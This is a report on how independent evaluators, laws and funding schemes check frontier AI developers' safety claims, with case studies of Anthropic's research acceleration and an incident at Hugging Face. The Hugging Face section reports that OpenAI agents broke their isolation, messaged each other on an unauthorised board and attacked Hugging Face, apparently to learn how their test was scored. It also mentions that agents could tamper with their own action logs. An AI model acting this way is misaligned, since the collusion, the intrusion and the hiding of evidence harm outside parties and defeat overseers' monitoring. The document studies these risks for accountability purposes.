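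Kirgis and colleagues asked people who knew the questions well to judge finished work, whereas Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher. They also separated the ability to carry out a study from the ability to draw sound conclusions from it, which developers can easily conflate in their claims about automated research. An agent may write and run all the code for a study and still reach conclusions that an expert wouldn't accept.

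Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The original authors may also have judged harshly, because they had worked on the same questions and might have preferred their own approach. The study provides little evidence about the stronger models that companies may use internally. It is most useful as a check on broad claims about released models, and other researchers could extend it to more papers.

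Some AI academics also accept grants or free computing from developers, or hope to work for them. But they can usually publish without a company's approval, and a university can support work that has no obvious customer.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence using 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven experts then graded the companies, each covering only the areas they knew. The overall score is the average of the six areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0.

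| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The evidence came mostly from public documents, along with news reports, benchmark results (some from Stanford University) and a 35-question survey. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Perhaps companies that take safety seriously are more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more good practices to credit. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. It also can't verify what companies tell it, so a company that overstated its safeguards could earn a higher grade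 than a more candid rival.

The survey asks companies about their financial and governance ties to each outside evaluator, and whether the evaluator depends on them commercially. System cards usually omit this information. The answers are public, so readers can compare them with what the evaluators disclose.

The institute also campaigns on AI policy. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. One indicator in the index is whether a company has endorsed this statement, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with its evaluator about policy. Companies gain marks on another indicator for answering the institute's survey.

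The direct effect on the scores is probably small. Information sharing has ten indicators and makes up a sixth of the overall score. If the experts weighted these indicators equally, the statement would account for one-sixtieth of the total, and moving from the lowest mark to the highest on it would add about 0.07 points. That is too little to close the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. The experts could choose their own weights, however, so the effect might be larger or smaller.

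The choice of the six areas matters more. Existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, counts as much as all the current harms combined. Someone more worried about privacy or discrimination would reasonably weight the areas differently. The panel also includes Sneha Revanur, whose organisation Encode advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger, a founding research director at UK AISI. The institute says it chose the panel for expertise and a lack of conflicts of interest, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether some experts graded more harshly than others.

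An advocacy group may still grade companies fairly. xAI received an F even though its founder, Elon Musk, gave the institute $10 million in 2015. The index is useful for comparing what companies disclose and promise, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens inside them. Readers can recalculate the overall scores with their own weights for the six areas.

### Different kinds of independence

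None of these bodies relies on fees from the developers it assesses, but they differ in how freely they can choose questions, obtain evidence and publish.

| Body | Choice of question | Access without the developer's consent | Freedom to publish | Main outside pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | Broad, within ministers' priorities | Released models only | Within its agreements with developers | Ministers, developers and the US government |
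| CAISI | Narrower, under its political mission | Released models only | Within its agreements and national security rules | The US administration and industry |
| EU AI Office | Within the AI Act | Models on the EU market, under legal powers | Within confidentiality rules | European politics and industrial policy |
| University researchers | Broad | Released models only | High | Funders and possible employers |
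| Future of Life Institute | Broad | Public documents | High | Its donors and its own policy goals |

UK AISI has the strongest published record of the three government bodies, but has no legal means of keeping its access. CAISI has technical and national security expertise, but its mission puts it closest to the industry it tests. University researchers and the Future of Life Institute can publish conclusions that developers dislike, but only those they can reach without developers' internal evidence. Only the EU AI Office can require access after a developer refuses, and it has not yet shown publicly how well that power works.

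## Laws and proposals to separate the payer from the evaluator

Several legislatures want private evaluators to check AI developers, alongside or instead of government institutes. Their rules can determine whether an evaluation is compulsory, who chooses the evaluator, who pays, who sets the question, and who sees the result. Illinois has made audits compulsory and California has set standards for auditors, but neither state stops a company from choosing and paying its own auditor.

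| Measure | Status | Compulsory? | Who chooses | Who pays | Who sets the question | Who sees the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yes, yearly | Developer | Developer | The law and the developer's own framework | Developer; the state and public get a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by January 2028 | No | Company | Company, at market rates | Left open | Left open |
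| California AB 1405 | Law, with a register due by January 2029 | No, but auditors must register | Left open | Usually the company | Other state laws | Company |
| Connecticut pilot | Law | No | – | – | The state | – |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Yes, every six months | – | – | Congress: are catastrophic risks being reduced? | – |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary code, published 2025 | In some cases, for developers that sign | Developer | – | Systemic risks | – |
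| White House accord | Signed September 2026, not legally enforceable | No, but signatories promise an external auditor | – | – | – | – |

A dash marks a point that published summaries of the measure don't settle.

As of December 2026, none of the American laws in the table yet required developers to undergo an audit. The FRONTIER AI Act was still a bill when Kalkar and colleagues compared these measures in October. The EU code requires independent assessments only in specified scenarios, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*.

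President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Kalkar and colleagues consider it self-regulation and fear that it will devalue independent verification.

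### Illinois lets the developer hire its auditor

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly independent audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and New York already had transparency laws for large developers. Illinois was the first state to add an audit requirement of this kind, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

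The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's main duties, which include publishing and following a safety framework. The developer writes that framework and defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore correctly report full compliance with a framework whose thresholds are much too high. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, but the Act doesn't require any testing of models.

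To protect the auditor's independence, the Act prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits payment that depends on the audit's results. A developer could obey both rules and still interview several audit firms, hire the one that seems most accommodating, and rehire it every year. The ban on financial interests probably doesn't cover the hope of future fees, because the Act expressly allows the developer to pay the auditor.

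The Act does more to improve access. It gives auditors a legal right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Under the voluntary agreements evaluators work with now, a developer can refuse to share them.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy, and if the attorney general asks to see the full report, the developer can still redact it. The state may therefore have to trust the auditor about passages it can't read. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as secrecy allows.

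Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a developer just above the revenue threshold for audits, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

The main advantage of the Illinois approach is that audits can start without new institutions. The audit report must also name the audit staff and disclose their conflicts of interest, so outsiders can at least see whom the developer hired. The approach could spread beyond Illinois. OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared legal framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

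### Licensed evaluators that nobody has to hire

California's SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The law doesn't require any company to have an independent assessment, though the press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, presents it as a framework for such assessments.

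The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. The IVO must also be independent of the company in its operations and management. A company may want an assessment because, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards counts as relevant evidence, though not as conclusive proof.

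California's companion law regulates a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell an audit of a company's compliance with California law on AI without registering with the state. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains several rules on independence:

- Auditors can't evaluate systems or controls that they helped to build.
- An individual can't seek or accept a job with the client during the audit.
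- An audit firm can't assign someone who worked for the client on the same subject in the previous 12 months.

An earlier version of the law would have banned auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets an auditor start negotiating such a job as soon as the audit ends. The auditor must tell the client about any serious gaps in access or evidence, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

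These laws could matter more if California later requires audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

Connecticut is trying the idea on a small scale. Its consumer protection department can approve up to five organisations for a pilot, and a policy institute will evaluate the results, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Companies volunteer for verification, and those that pass can use it as supporting evidence in civil cases. In a statement that Fathom published, Johns Hopkins University professor Gillian Hadfield said that the government sets the safety outcomes, licensed experts check them, and companies opt in for the benefits. Fathom campaigns for this model, so the institute's evaluation will be better evidence of whether it works than her statement.

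The FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed through the US Commerce Department. A separate federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, proposes similar audits and would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That protection could encourage evaluators to publish unwelcome findings, but it would leave people with little recourse against careless evaluators.

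Licensing can exclude unqualified evaluators, but a company can still pick the most lenient of those that remain. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities. As Kalkar and colleagues describe, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on ratings that badly understated the risk.

### How other industries separate payment from choice

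Taxes could pay for evaluations, but the companies that create a risk can also pay without choosing who examines them. American drug companies, for example, have paid fees since 1992 that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, but they can't take their applications to a more lenient agency.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by an outside expert, called a skilled person. Either the firm or the regulator appoints the expert, and the firm pays in both cases. Illinois could fairly easily copy the version that takes the choice away from the firm, by letting the state appoint the auditor while the developer still pays.

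Kalkar and colleagues also draw on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. Companies must pay the fees that fund it. The board shows that a legal levy can support an independent overseer, but companies still pay the firms that audit their accounts.

Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board for six years. The board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content, still depends on Meta for further funding. An AI evaluator with similar funding would become less secure as the next payment approached.

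### How a pooled fund would work

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would collect money from developers and then choose and pay the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues also propose such a fund, but the two proposals differ in several details.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest a levy on each leading company of 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in 2025, top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. They compare this with what large American companies pay for financial audits.

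Kalkar and colleagues would base the fee on the expected work, taking into account how many model families a company has, how much they change and how complex the assessment is. This method would suit a company that spends little but builds a risky model. However, the fee would be harder to calculate, and companies could dispute which changes count. A public body would approve the fees and the fund's budget.

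In one known case, METR's part in investigating the attack on Hugging Face required about $400,000 worth of AI model use, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A contribution of $10 million would cover 25 bills of that size, not counting salaries. With a fund, evaluators would no longer need such gifts from the companies they were investigating.

Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would address antitrust concerns about competitors pooling resources. The Frontier Model Forum would recruit the founding companies and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund.

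Kalkar and colleagues would make payment into the fund a legal duty and bar companies and evaluators from governing it. The administrator would divide the money among assessments, a protected reserve, grants for better methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and its own costs. The reserve would pay for incident investigations and for independent repeat tests like those in the Gujarat trial. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use.

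A separate oversight body would decide which organisations can do which kinds of evaluation. An organisation qualified to assess AI tutors in schools wouldn't automatically qualify to test AI models' hacking abilities. The oversight body would review a random sample of each evaluator's work, along with high-stakes cases and credible complaints, but would not conduct evaluations itself. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense, and could lose its qualification after serious or repeated failures.

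Evaluators would bid for the work by submitting a plan that set out the question, the methods and the evidence they needed. A committee whose members served fixed terms and followed conflict-of-interest rules would choose among the bids. Suppose three teams bid $1.2 million, $1.8 million and $2.4 million to test a model's biology skills. If the cheapest plan left out laboratory protocols that the assessment required, the committee would reject it before comparing prices. The developer could object to either remaining team because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but couldn't choose between them.

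Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate evaluators after a set period, as Britain does with the auditors of listed companies. This would limit overly close relationships between evaluators and companies, though each new team would need time to learn how the company worked.

The administrator would pay a fixed fee in stages, for example after data collection and after the final report. Payment would depend on whether qualified staff had followed the approved plan. Evaluators would get no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults, since a bonus for faults could encourage them to exaggerate trivial ones.

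Price would still matter among the bids that met the standard, so an evaluator could win work by planning just enough testing to qualify. The Gujarat trial avoided this risk by fixing fees in advance. Kalkar and colleagues propose reducing it by letting past quality reviews influence future assignments.

Disputes about access and disputes about findings would go to different bodies. If a developer refused to provide its monitoring logs, it would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. Evaluators could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding information.

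If a developer disputed a finding, the administrator would appoint a panel of evaluators who hadn't worked on the original assessment. For example, the developer might argue that a safeguard failed only under settings that customers never use, and the panel could repeat the attack with ordinary settings. The reserve would pay the panel, and any remaining disagreement would stay on the record. The company and the oversight body would see the full report, while the public would get a standard statement of its scope, result and limitations.

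### Levels of assurance and conflicts of interest

Separating the payer from the evaluator doesn't determine how thorough an audit is. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would tell readers how much confidence an audit can support:

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Recommended use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | Baseline for frontier AI |
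| AAL-2 | A broader view of company-wide risk, with more non-public evidence | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Conclusions about the company that take fewer of its statements on trust | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |

The levels measure confidence in the audit, not the safety of the company, so an AAL-2 audit could find serious dangers where an AAL-1 audit of another company found none. Illinois's law doesn't specify a level, so two audits that satisfy it could justify very different degrees of confidence.

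Readers also need to know about the auditor's conflicts of interest. AEF-1, the standard that Transluce will follow in reporting on its work at OpenAI, addresses these conflicts partly through disclosure. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding if they distrust the arrangement, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

Kalkar and colleagues endorse a 2025 recommendation by Stosz and colleagues that people should recuse themselves from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in it. They would also ban IVOs from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and overlooked signs of fraud.

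Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. California's final law includes a waiting period only for people moving from a company to its auditor.

### Too few evaluators

A fund can choose among independent evaluators only if there are enough of them. If only three teams in the country can assess a model's biological risks, and one has a conflict of interest while another is busy, the committee has to pick the third. Illinois developers will need auditors with experience in frontier model safety from January 2028, about 18 months after the governor signed the law. Kalkar and colleagues report that the criteria and institutions for certifying these auditors don't yet exist.

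The fund's grants could help new organisations enter the field, and several specialists could work as a consortium. But training evaluators takes time, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude some of the most experienced people. Lawmakers could begin with the few largest developers and the most serious risks, then extend the duty as the workforce grew. This would further delay evaluation of everyday harms, which frontier-focused laws already neglect.

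### Who might capture the fund

Companies that no longer control individual evaluators could still gain influence over the fund that pays those evaluators. This risk is greater if contributions are voluntary. If five companies contributed a total of $150 million and one of them gave $50 million, that company could threaten to withdraw a third of the budget after a harsh report. Koivula and Tlaie's proposal would increase the risk because it gives a founding role to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers.

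A compulsory levy stops companies from threatening to withdraw funding, but they could still lobby legislators to lower the levy or narrow the fund's remit. They could also influence the standards. California requires the working groups behind its IVO criteria to include engineers from competing AI companies, along with safety experts. Regulators need that expertise, and rivals may check one another's claims, but they share an interest in standards that are cheap to meet.

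Government control has risks too. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, the Commerce Department would license evaluators, but it also oversees CAISI, whose mission includes promoting American AI. Any administration would find it harder to influence a fund whose leaders serve fixed terms and whose income is set by law. For that reason, Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to insulate the oversight body from political shifts and funding restrictions.

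### Methods that aren't ready

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told lawmakers that AI auditing lacked objective standards and that a register without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. Businesses that might face audits have an interest in delay, but the criticism is largely correct. The final law requires auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

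Auditors can already check whether a company published its framework, tested a model before release and followed its own approval procedure, but they have no validated method for showing that the model won't sabotage its developer. Kalkar and colleagues would start with the questions evaluators can answer reliably, add others as methods improve, and require evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists.

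This is a good reason to delay some conclusions, but not to delay all audits. Auditors could find out whether a company followed its own rules even without an agreed way to measure deception.

### Leaks

Every new evaluator who sees a developer's secrets adds to the risk of a leak, so rotating evaluators would increase that risk. Kalkar and colleagues propose reducing it with security checks on evaluators, controlled data rooms, and penalties that include losing their designation. They acknowledge that nobody has established how much protection the information needs.

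Illinois lets developers keep material on their premises and ban copying or note-taking. These precautions protect secrets but make it harder for an auditor to defend a disputed finding. California requires registered auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for ten years, so an auditor who wanted one investigation to satisfy both states might have to negotiate access to records it couldn't keep.

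A disputes panel needs access to the same evidence. The developer could store a sealed copy for the panel, which would protect the developer's secrets and prevent the developer from changing the records after a bad finding.

### What a certificate can hide

An official certificate can make people trust a system more than the evidence justifies. To reduce this risk, SB 813 requires California's agency to state that its criteria don't amount to an endorsement of any AI system, but customers may never see that statement. A company's advertisement could truthfully mention a "state-designated evaluator" without disclosing that the evaluator had checked only one version or lacked important records.

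Legal benefits make the problem worse, because a company that can use verification to defend itself in court has a reason to seek the narrowest assessment that earns the benefit. Connecticut's pilot and California's rule on evidence both create this incentive, although a California court can still give little weight to a weak audit.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when important assumptions no longer hold. A certificate could then expire months before its printed expiry date if there were a major model update or a serious incident. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. The certificate would be most useful to customers if it linked to the evaluator's public statement, including what the evaluator had asked for but not received.

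## How to judge a developer's safety claim

Compulsory audits in Illinois don't begin until 2028, so for now readers have to judge most safety claims from what developers and their evaluators choose to publish. In two cases from 2026, outsiders examined internal evidence on a subject the developer had also written about, so readers can compare the two accounts.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

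Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where the company's AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Faster progress leaves less time to check each model before it starts helping with the next one.

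In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, thezvi reported, but it did not claim a doubling.

In an assessment published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. The assessment covered only well-specified tasks, the kind that a program or a language model can grade.

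These statements are easy to confuse with one another, and with two other figures in circulation:

| Source of the figure | What it measures | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's August risk report | How much faster research goes because of AI | Less than 2 times |
| METR's assessment | How much faster Anthropic's models improve, for any reason | About 2 times |
| Kwa's calculation | How much more a researcher produces thanks to coding agents | More than 2 times |
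| Polls of Anthropic's staff | How much faster staff feel at their own work | About 12 times |

The polls are the weakest evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and their average answer was about double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for computing power, and the experiment may lead nowhere.

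Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that each line of code was as good as before and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He noted that others at METR disagreed and that only Claude had checked his mathematics.

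METR's estimate relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that Anthropic's rate of improvement after October 2025 was 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For example, an index that rose by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 points a year afterwards would show this increase.

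The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 also drew on other evidence.

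The estimate also depends on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

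METR also included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to run them, so its analysis relied on Anthropic's internal scores. Any error in those scores would probably have carried over into METR's estimate.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Anthropic and METR can both be right, because Anthropic's claim was only about AI's effect. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and other factors caused the rest. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

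Suppose Anthropic used to make 100 units of progress a year and now makes 200. If AI accounts for 80 of the extra 100 units, Anthropic would make 120 without it. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it (200 divided by 120), which is less than a doubling. If the total had tripled and AI's share of the increase were the same, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. METR's range therefore includes values on both sides of Anthropic's threshold.

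This arithmetic is inconclusive because the 80% is a subjective guess, and METR said that its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI causing a doubling by itself. Anthropic's claim also dates from August, while METR's estimate was for October, by which time Anthropic had trained two more models.

METR's more serious criticism was about how Anthropic had presented its evidence. METR read both the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", Brinsa reports. METR calculated that one of the main indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly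 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold. According to Scripps News, METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Someone who read only the public version could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was not close to the threshold.

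METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. As with the February report, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk but disputed part of the argument for it.

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told potential investors in its prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said that this model had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements can both be true, because the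 system card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go.

The prospectus is not a neutral source, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and rapid progress may attract investors. But companies can be sued for hiding important risks from investors, which gives them a reason to disclose a threshold they expect to cross.

### How far readers can trust METR's estimate

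METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted some of it, so the published benchmark analysis is only part of METR's case. The public version includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. The table shows where the gaps are, but readers can't check the missing evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a plausible reason to hide a research method, but less obviously a reason for the August report to omit how close the company's own estimate was to two.

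McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including its position on the thresholds in its safety policy. Anthropic does not seem to have done so by early December. The analysis would be most useful if it explained how Anthropic separates AI's contribution from the effects of hiring and other changes, since METR found no consensus on this among Anthropic's staff.

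Most of the METR team who worked on the assessment accepted the estimate of about two, but not all did. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who described the work as her colleagues', went further than the report and said that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold. An evaluator that discloses such disagreements gives readers a better idea of how much judgement went into the conclusion.

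METR depended on Anthropic for data and for some of the analysis. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR did this analysis and commented on the results, according to a passage of METR's report that thezvi quotes. They probably understood the data better than anyone else. But they could also have passed on Anthropic's usual way of interpreting it, and a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff would have had limited time to try other interpretations.

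The estimate is more credible because METR's team, according to thezvi, hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and because METR published reasons why its figure might be too high. But the result also suited Anthropic in one respect, because its chief executive had been warning since September that AI was speeding up its own development. METR's agreement with him is therefore weaker evidence of independence than its criticism of the August report.

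Outsiders who use only public data can provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capabilities in April. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. These first appeared in 2024, within the period METR used as its baseline, so Epoch AI was probably measuring an earlier acceleration. Its findings show that progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research, but they neither confirm nor refute METR's estimate for October.

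### The Hugging Face breach

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and the public learned of it from Hugging Face on 16 July. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR published a brief investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, without payment from OpenAI.

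The two accounts agree on how many agents took part. Fortune reported about 700 of some 1,200 in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI hadn't authorised.

This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the investigators relied on OpenAI's records. Two people who count the entries in the same log should get the same total even if the log is incomplete. Hugging Face's records could independently confirm the intrusion, but would be much less likely to show how many agents cooperated to carry it out.

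The agents' motive is harder to establish. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring system worked, although stealing the answers would be the more obvious motive. The distinction matters for prevention because a developer can stop an agent from stealing answers by storing them somewhere else, but an agent trying to learn how it is scored might have a reason to probe any system connected with its evaluation.

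The investigators had to infer motive from what the agents wrote and did. They had only six days on site and relied on error-prone AI agents for much of the analysis. Their conclusion about motive therefore deserves less confidence than the basic facts of the attack.

Such an investigation is easier to judge if the evaluator states beforehand what it should achieve. On 28 July METR published a list of questions that outside investigators should answer after an incident like this, along with the access they might need. Readers can compare the August report with that list, which METR couldn't have written to fit its findings because it published the list first.

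In October METR warned that AI systems could hide evidence of their own misbehaviour. It argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as other critical security systems. If agents had tampered with those records in July, OpenAI and the outside investigators could both have missed the same events.

### What a favourable report is worth

A simple calculation shows how much access and freedom to publish each add to a reader's confidence. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the actual rates for evaluators of frontier AI.

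Suppose a developer claims that a model is safe, and a serious flaw would make the claim false. The calculation uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance, before any test, that the model has a serious flaw
- *d* is the chance that the evaluator finds the flaw if there is one
- *q* is the share of found flaws that the evaluator reports openly
- *r* is the share of found flaws that end up softened into a favourable report
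- *s* is the chance that the public hears nothing when the evaluator found nothing

The remaining found flaws, a share of 1 − *q* − *r*, lead to silence. The calculation ignores false alarms, so a sound model never gets an unfavourable report. There are four ways to arrive at a favourable report or silence:

| Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| A: flawed model, favourable report | *p* × ((1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) + *dr*) |
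| B: sound model, favourable report | (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) |
| C: flawed model, silence | *p* × ((1 − *d*)*s* + *d*(1 − *q* − *r*)) |
| D: sound model, silence | (1 − *p*)*s* |

After a favourable report, the chance of a flaw is A / (A + B). After silence, it is C / (C + D).

The table compares three kinds of evaluator on 1,000 models, of which 200 have a serious flaw (*p* = 0.2). It assumes that one in ten tests that find nothing leads to silence (*s* = 0.1). The developer hires the first evaluator and restricts what it can see and publish. The second can publish freely but has little access, and the third has deep access and can publish freely.

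| | Restricted commissioned test | Free outsider, little access | Deep access, free publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumptions | *d* = 0.5, *q* = 0.5, *r* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.3, *q* = 1, *r* = 0 | *d* = 0.8, *q* = 1, *r* = 0 |
| Flaws reported openly | 50 | 60 | 160 |
| Favourable reports | 830 | 846 | 756 |
| Flawed models among them | 110 | 126 | 36 |
| Chance of a flaw after a favourable report | 13% | 15% | 5% |
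| Cases of silence | 120 | 94 | 84 |
| Flawed models among them | 40 | 14 | 4 |
| Chance of a flaw after silence | 33% | 15% | 5% |

The commissioned evaluator misses the flaw in 100 of the 200 flawed models, and 90 of those 100 get a favourable report. Another 20 flawed models get a favourable report because somebody softened a finding. A favourable report therefore lowers the estimated chance that a model is flawed from 20% to 13%, which is a useful but modest reduction.

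The outsider reports every flaw it finds but misses 140, so the chance of a flaw after one of its favourable reports is slightly higher, at 15%. The evaluator with less freedom gives more reassurance because its greater access lets it find more flaws, and when it doesn't report a finding, it usually publishes nothing rather than a favourable report. The outsider still tells the public about more flaws, 60 compared with 50.

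When evaluators have deep access and can publish freely, only 36 flawed models get a favourable report. The chance that a model with a favourable report is flawed falls to 5%, and the public learns about 160 of the 200 flaws.

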